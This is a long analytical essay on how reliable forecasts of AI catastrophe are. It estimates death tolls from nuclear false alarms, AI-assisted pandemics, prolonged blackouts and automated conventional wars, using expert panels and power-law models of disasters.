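In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely at all on forecasts of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop, so forecasters have to use personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

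Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't show whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster might overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But such events almost never happen, so the mistake barely affects the forecaster's score. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of identifying the better forecaster with one standard scoring method, and about a trillion with another.

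They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring methods also impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, which makes it safer to guess high.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. So their forecasts are more than guesswork, at least over three years.

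The superforecasters and experts were equally accurate, which also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that governments that trust any of these estimates should trust the superforecasters' lower ones. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and LEAP's experts expect faster progress to make catastrophes more likely, so forecasts from 2022 might be too low. Still, 38 short-term questions are a weak test of anyone's ability to judge rare disasters.

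Philip Tetlock, whose research introduced the idea of superforecasters, agrees that people often have very little ability to predict. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, he thinks the language experts use is part of the problem. A number lets others see how much two people disagree. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, similarly says that both groups may be wrong, but that publishing their estimates lets readers see where each starts and work out why they disagree.

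Publishing a single median can hide that disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated surveys of the same people may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Repeated surveys can't correct a persistent bias that the whole panel shares.

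Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is about extinction and is weaker for the claimed range. Dam failures, industrial accidents and epidemics have killed 10,000 people or more, so forecasters have some past disasters to compare, even if nobody knows how to adjust their frequency for AI. A death toll in this range also wouldn't require superintelligence, because an ordinary software error could cause it if the software controlled something dangerous enough.

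Researchers should also be able to check some of the forecasts within a few years. If each of 18 risks has at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, the expected number that do so is at least 1.8, whether or not the risks are linked. If none had done so by then, that would be good reason to think the Delphi averages were too high. However, the scale's "global breakdown of truth and trust" has no clear test, so experts could argue for years about whether it had happened.

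Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay replied that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, people can't be confident that restrictions would do harm either. The reader agreed with choosing policies that work across a range of risk estimates, but wanted that range to include high ones.

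### What the panels measured about rivalry

None of these panels compared the chance of a deadly accident with and without rivalry between states. The Conditional Trees interviews asked how an arms race would change forecasts of extinction, and the survey of national security practitioners asked whether AI would make escalation more likely. Neither estimated the additional deaths from unsafe deployment.

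LEAP's two futures differ in how fast AI progresses, which matters here if a race speeds up that progress. Suppose a race raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, with slow progress the only alternative. Under the median forecasts for 2050, the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would rise from 1.8% to 2.6%. This calculation covers only the effect of speed, not shortened tests, and the forecasts for each future already include whatever racing the experts expected.

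The 20% and 40% are invented, and an earlier LEAP question doesn't supply real figures. It asked participants to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that the answers aren't probabilities. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects the panel to agree about what has happened by 2030, should think the most likely share choosing "rapid" is close to zero. The institute revised its report after the criticism.

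The Delphi study's competitive dynamics category is closer to the subject, but it combines companies with "state-like actors". One expert compared AI companies to car and chemical firms that had sold products they knew to be harmful, which is a reason to expect unsafe AI whether or not states compete. Other categories probably include some effects of state rivalry too. An expert who gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm used the example of states secretly developing autonomous weapons.

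With precautions, the experts' estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 17% to 7%, a larger proportional fall than for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts were told to assume that governments and organisations would make the effort to take precautions, though rivalry is a reason they might not. The estimates may therefore mean that the experts think racing is fairly easy to restrain if that effort is made. MIT says in its summary of the study that the whole world could still be at risk from dangerous AI if one country adopts rules on it and others don't.

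It is also unclear what the two scenarios mean in practice. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of precautions short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies already work to make AI controllable because customers want products that do what they ask. Some safety work would therefore continue under business as usual. Experts who disagreed about how much would give different probabilities, even if they agreed about how dangerous AI is.

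## Calculating deaths from specific kinds of failure

None of the expert panels asked about tolls between 10,000 and a million deaths. Another way to estimate a toll is to start with a specific failure and estimate how many people it would affect, how long it would last and what share of those people would die. The results differ enormously between a nuclear false alarm, a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help, a long failure of power or health systems, and a conventional war that automated systems start or widen.

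### A false alarm that leads to nuclear use

If Blue's early-warning system reported missiles that didn't exist and Blue launched in response, the number of deaths would depend on how many weapons each side fired and at which targets. Judging by Hiroshima and Nagasaki, one weapon used on a city could kill roughly 100,000 people.

Published estimates for larger nuclear exchanges start far above a million deaths. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between the United States and Russia that began with conventional fighting in Europe, and estimated 34 million deaths within hours. They assumed that each side would end by attacking the other's 30 largest cities, and they left out later deaths from fallout. The same year, Brian Toon and colleagues estimated 50 to 125 million deaths if India and Pakistan fired 250 weapons at each other's cities. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues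 included famine caused by smoke blocking sunlight, and estimated more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. Those two figures depend heavily on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have calculated much smaller amounts.

A false alarm would therefore cause a death toll in the claimed range only if the exchange stopped after one or a few weapons. That could happen if both governments discovered the mistake quickly. But a leader who believes hundreds of missiles are coming has little reason to fire just one.

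Rivalry can lead a state to put the warning system into service too early, and it can also affect decisions during the crisis. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), leaders may fear that pausing to check a warning will look weak or lose them the advantage of moving first. An AI-assisted conventional strike could also hit radars or command posts that the rival uses for its nuclear forces, and the rival might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. *Converging Risks* also says that nuclear safeguards remain robust in many settings.

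### A pandemic that began with AI's help

To cause an epidemic, someone would have to obtain and release a dangerous pathogen, which would then have to spread faster than health authorities could contain it. AI might help someone obtain the pathogen, although laboratory skill and materials are still serious obstacles. Once a disease is spreading, the death toll no longer depends on whether AI was involved, so past epidemics are a reasonable guide.

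*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, which is within the claimed range, but one in ten killed more than about 6.5 million. The true median is probably lower, because historians are more likely to have missed small outbreaks than large ones.

A deliberate release could be worse than most natural outbreaks. In 2018, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran an exercise, Clade X, in which an engineered virus killed 150 million people in under two years. The organisers assumed that the virus spread easily, that it killed a substantial share of those infected and that no vaccine was available for most of that time. For comparison, the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021.

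The most direct estimate of likelihood comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% per year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and to only 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place. If these annual chances stayed constant for the 24 years to the end of 2050, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 7%, 30% and 9% respectively.

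Rivalry affects this pathway less directly. A government that wants to stay ahead may let companies release capable models before the safeguards work. A state that fears a rival's biological research may also expand its own. Secrecy can then delay the response to an accident, as it did in Sverdlovsk.

### Months without power or hospitals

Hurricane Maria cut off electricity to nearly all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and some homes went without it for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February in a population of about 3.3 million, or roughly 90 per 100,000 people. At that rate, a blackout lasting months would have to affect about 11 million people to kill 10,000, and 1.1 billion to kill a million.

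The rate may be too high for a blackout alone, since the hurricane also wrecked roads, homes and water supplies. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from outside, so the rate may be too low for a blackout across a continent. William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attacks, told Congress in 2008 that only about a tenth of Americans might survive the loss of their infrastructure, which would mean hundreds of millions of deaths. He was responding to a figure from a novel, and acknowledged that nobody had experience of such a loss in so large a country. His estimate also assumes that repairs and outside help fail almost completely.

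Short failures kill far fewer people. One study attributed about 90 excess deaths in New York City to the blackout of August 2003, which lasted little more than a day. An AI failure could therefore kill tens of thousands of people in this way only if something prevented repairs, such as physical damage to equipment that takes months to replace.

Rival states prepare attacks on each other's power grids, and a tool they develop in a hurry may spread beyond its target. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and did more than $10 billion in damage.

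### A conventional war

Two states might start fighting because an autonomous patrol boat fired on the wrong ship, or a small clash might widen because automated defences on both sides kept responding. Deaths in a war that would not otherwise have happened count as AI-caused, even if soldiers kill each other on purpose. If AI widens a war that would have happened anyway, only the additional deaths count.

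The Center for Strategic and International Studies published the results of war games in 2023 about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In typical games, about 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops died in the first few weeks. The games excluded nuclear weapons and included no estimate of civilian deaths, and a real war might last much longer.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. At that rate, 12 or 13 more would begin by the end of 2050, and five or six of them would kill at least 10,000 people in battle. If an automated system's mistake started one in a hundred wars of that size, the chance of at least one by the end of 2050 would be about 5%. If it started one in twenty, the chance would be about 24%. Nobody knows the real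 share. Large wars have also been less frequent since 1940, although Clauset found that such a quiet period could easily be due to chance.

Rivalry contributes to this kind of failure from the beginning by putting opposing forces close together and encouraging each side to let machines respond first. It can also keep a war going after both governments know how it started.

The table shows roughly what each death toll would require. The war figures come from applying Clauset's results to wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

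| Pathway | 10,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths | A million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | One weapon on a base near a town | One weapon on a city | Several weapons on cities |
| Pandemic | An outbreak like Ebola in West Africa, 2014 to 2016 | Somewhat less than the 2009 influenza | Similar to the 1968 influenza |
| Loss of power for months | 11 million people affected | 110 million people affected | 1.1 billion people affected |
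| Conventional war | 45% of wars between states | 13% | 4% |

Death tolls from war fit the claimed range best. Most published estimates of nuclear deaths are far above it, while tolls from past infrastructure failures are mostly below it. Epidemic death tolls can be below, within or above the range.

### Why a few events cause most of the deaths

The average toll of the 72 epidemics was 4.9 million deaths, about 64 times the median, because a few plagues killed enormous numbers of people. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large events are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. In Clauset's example, if Americans' heights followed a distribution like this with today's average, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

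The usual formula for a heavy tail is a power law:

P(at least x deaths) = P(at least m deaths) × (m/x)^a

Here m is a starting threshold and a is the exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If a is 1, an event ten times as large is a tenth as likely. If a is 0.5, it is about a third as likely.

Tails like this arise when a process grows by multiplying. *Superspreading and Heterogeneity in Epidemics* (2022) describes a gamble in which a player tosses a coin until it lands on tails. The payout starts at 2 and doubles with each head. Half of all rounds pay only 2, but the average payout is infinite, because each extra head halves the probability and doubles the prize. Epidemics grow in a similar way, since most infected people infect nobody while a few infect many. Wars can also grow this way, as each escalation brings in more troops or another country. If the process has a fixed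 chance of stopping each time the death toll grows tenfold, the tolls follow a power law, and the exponent measures how hard the process is to stop.

Researchers report exponents in different forms. Clauset's figure for wars between states is 1.53, but it describes the probability of exactly x deaths. For the probability of at least x deaths, one subtracts 1, which gives 0.53. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a measure that has to be inverted, and their 1.5 for 565 conflicts over two thousand years becomes 0.67. Their 1.62 for epidemics becomes 0.62. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives figures for disasters and accidents, and *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives one for single attacks or battles within a war. In comparable form,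 they are:

| Type of event | Exponent a | Chance that remains when the toll is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters of all kinds | 0.48 | 33% |
| Wars between states | 0.53 | 30% |
| Epidemics | 0.62 | 24% |
| Armed conflicts over two thousand years | 0.67 | 21% |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 0.81 | 15% |
| Single events within a war | about 1.5 | 3% |

The distribution of deaths has a much thinner tail for single events than for whole wars, because one war can include thousands of such events. An AI malfunction may resemble a single attack, while a linked series of malfunctions may resemble a war.

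The evidence for power laws is weaker than the precise exponents suggest. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the epidemic data and found that distributions with lighter tails could explain them equally well. Clauset's power law holds only for wars above 7,061 battle deaths, and there were only 51 of those.

### A worked example for AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 62% and the 6% from McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, can serve as two points on a power law. The first is the chance of an AI event with at least 50 deaths by 2050, and the second is the chance of one with more than a million. The calculation has four steps:

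1. A million is 20,000 times 50, and 62% is 10.3 times 6%.
2. The exponent is the logarithm of 10.3 divided by the logarithm of 20,000, which is about 0.236.
3. The chance of at least 10,000 deaths is 62% × (50/10,000)^0.236, or about 18%.
4. Subtracting the 6% for more than a million deaths leaves about 12% for a toll between 10,000 and a million.

The two points don't really belong on one curve. AI experts gave the 62% estimate in 2026, and it includes events that do great damage but kill nobody. Superforecasters gave the 6% estimate about three years earlier, and it also requires unintended deaths and a weak government response.

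Some of these defects can be roughly corrected. In Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters put the chance of an insufficient policy response at 69%. If that figure also applies to the superforecasters' question, the chance of a million unintended deaths, regardless of the policy response, is about 8.7% (6% divided by 0.69). Replacing the 6% with the Forecasting Research Institute's own estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 would avoid mixing panels. Those estimates are 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

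| Assumption | Exponent | At least 10,000 deaths | Between 10,000 and a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.24 | 18% | 12% |
| Only half of the 62% involves 50 deaths | 0.17 | 13% | 7% |
| No condition about a weak response | 0.20 | 22% | 13% |
| One panel, slow progress | 0.25 | 17% | 11% |
| One panel, rapid progress | 0.15 | 28% | 14% |
| 62%, then the exponent for wars between states | 0.53 | 4% | 3% |
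| 62%, then the exponent for accidents | 0.81 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The first five results are similar, but they all assume a power law between the two points. Without that assumption, the original figures allow anything from 0% to 56% for the claimed range. For example, the forecasters might expect nearly all AI events to kill fewer than 1,000 people and a few to kill millions.

The exponent of 0.24 is less than half the one for wars. On this curve, 58% of the probability remains each time the death toll grows tenfold, compared with 30% for wars. Part of the gap arises because the 62% is the chance of at least one event, and there could be several. Converting both forecasts into expected numbers of events raises the exponent to 0.28, still far below all the historical figures. Correcting for damage-only events or for the weak response would widen the gap.

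One explanation is that forecasters expect AI failures to be unusually hard to stop once they start to spread. Another is that people overestimate the chance of extreme events, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. We can't tell from the comparison which is right, but anyone who accepts the 12% is assuming that AI disasters will grow more readily than wars or plagues have.

Forecasters also disagree greatly about the upper point, the chance that AI kills at least a million people. One member of Samotsvety gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 70% chance that AI would then kill a million people, for a combined chance of 28%. Using 28% instead of 6% would raise the chance of at least 10,000 deaths to about 41% and make the expected number of deaths much higher, but the chance of between 10,000 and a million deaths would hardly change, at about 13%.

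### Small typical tolls and enormous averages

On the original curve, half of all events with at least 50 deaths would kill fewer than about 950 people. The expected number of deaths is far higher and depends almost entirely on the largest event considered. The next table caps the death toll and counts any larger event as equal to the cap.

| Largest event considered | Expected deaths | Share from events that kill fewer than a million |
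|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 79,000 | 24% |
| 10 million | 460,000 | 4% |
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 0.7% |
| 8 billion | 75 million | 0.02% |

Raising the limit from a million people to everyone alive multiplies the expected deaths by nearly a thousand, even though the two forecasts and the typical toll stay the same.

A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite average unless something limits how large the values can get. World population is the obvious limit for deaths. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) discusses this problem for epidemics and Cirillo and Taleb's method for building the limit into the calculation. Their method raises their estimate of the average from 4.9 million deaths per epidemic to 7 million, because the historical record probably doesn't include the worst possible epidemic.

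For AI, however, extending the curve to 8 billion deaths implies a 0.7% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050. The curve's own forecasters would reject this, as the superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' main survey gave an average chance of extinction by 2100 of 0.25%. The forecast of 75 million is therefore unreliable. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that planners should pay most attention to extremes and avoid relying on averages. For a claim about tens of thousands to a million deaths, the probability of passing each threshold is also more informative than the expected toll, because it doesn't depend on a guess about the largest possible disaster.

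### Few deaths so far

A sceptic of these curves could point out that the infrastructure failures and cyberattacks forecasters most expect have killed very few people. The economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The NotPetya cyberattack caused $10 billion in damage, but nobody has firmly attributed a death to it. In one question, McCaslin and colleagues count a cyberattack that kills or injures just 100 people by 2050 as a warning sign.

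AI's own record is similar. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on a database of more than 1,200 incidents and near misses gathered since November 2020. The database relies on journalists, so it overrepresents striking cases. That bias strengthens the objection, because journalists would be very unlikely to miss an AI failure that killed 10,000 people.

The tolls are low because hospitals have generators and paper records, grid operators can run equipment by hand, and engineers usually restore a failed system within days. An attacker who wants money also has little reason to kill anyone.

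But a short record is weak evidence when death tolls are heavy-tailed. If death tolls from AI failures followed the same exponent as those from wars, only about one in 17 events with at least 50 deaths would reach 10,000. There would be a nearly even chance that none of the first dozen such events was that large.

The other reply is that past failures were mostly separate, while AI failures may be correlated, with many systems failing together for the same reason. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". According to this theory, small faults can combine into a disaster in a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, even if each part seems to work as intended. Backup systems help when one hospital fails, but they are much less useful if the same fault disables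 the backup or if every nearby hospital needs help at once.

Correlated failures already happen, and correlation increases how many people a failure reaches but not how long it lasts. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone operations. It caused no known mass deaths, because the cause was clear within hours and technicians could repair the machines.

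The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how a delayed response adds to the death toll. Every 737 MAX had the same flaw in its automated flight-control software, which was much simpler than modern AI. Regulators let the fleet keep flying after the first crash, in October 2018, and a second crash five months later brought the total deaths to 346. If the fault had appeared in every aircraft on the same day, thousands could have died before anyone could ground the fleet.

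Stix and colleagues recommend checking how a failure could spread to connected systems before an AI system is used for anything important. They also expect malfunctions to continue even if researchers learn to give AI the right goals, which makes it important to be able to switch systems off. Rivalry could weaken this safeguard too. A government that found a fault in its automated defences might hesitate to disable them while its rival's kept running, and more people could die with each day of delay.
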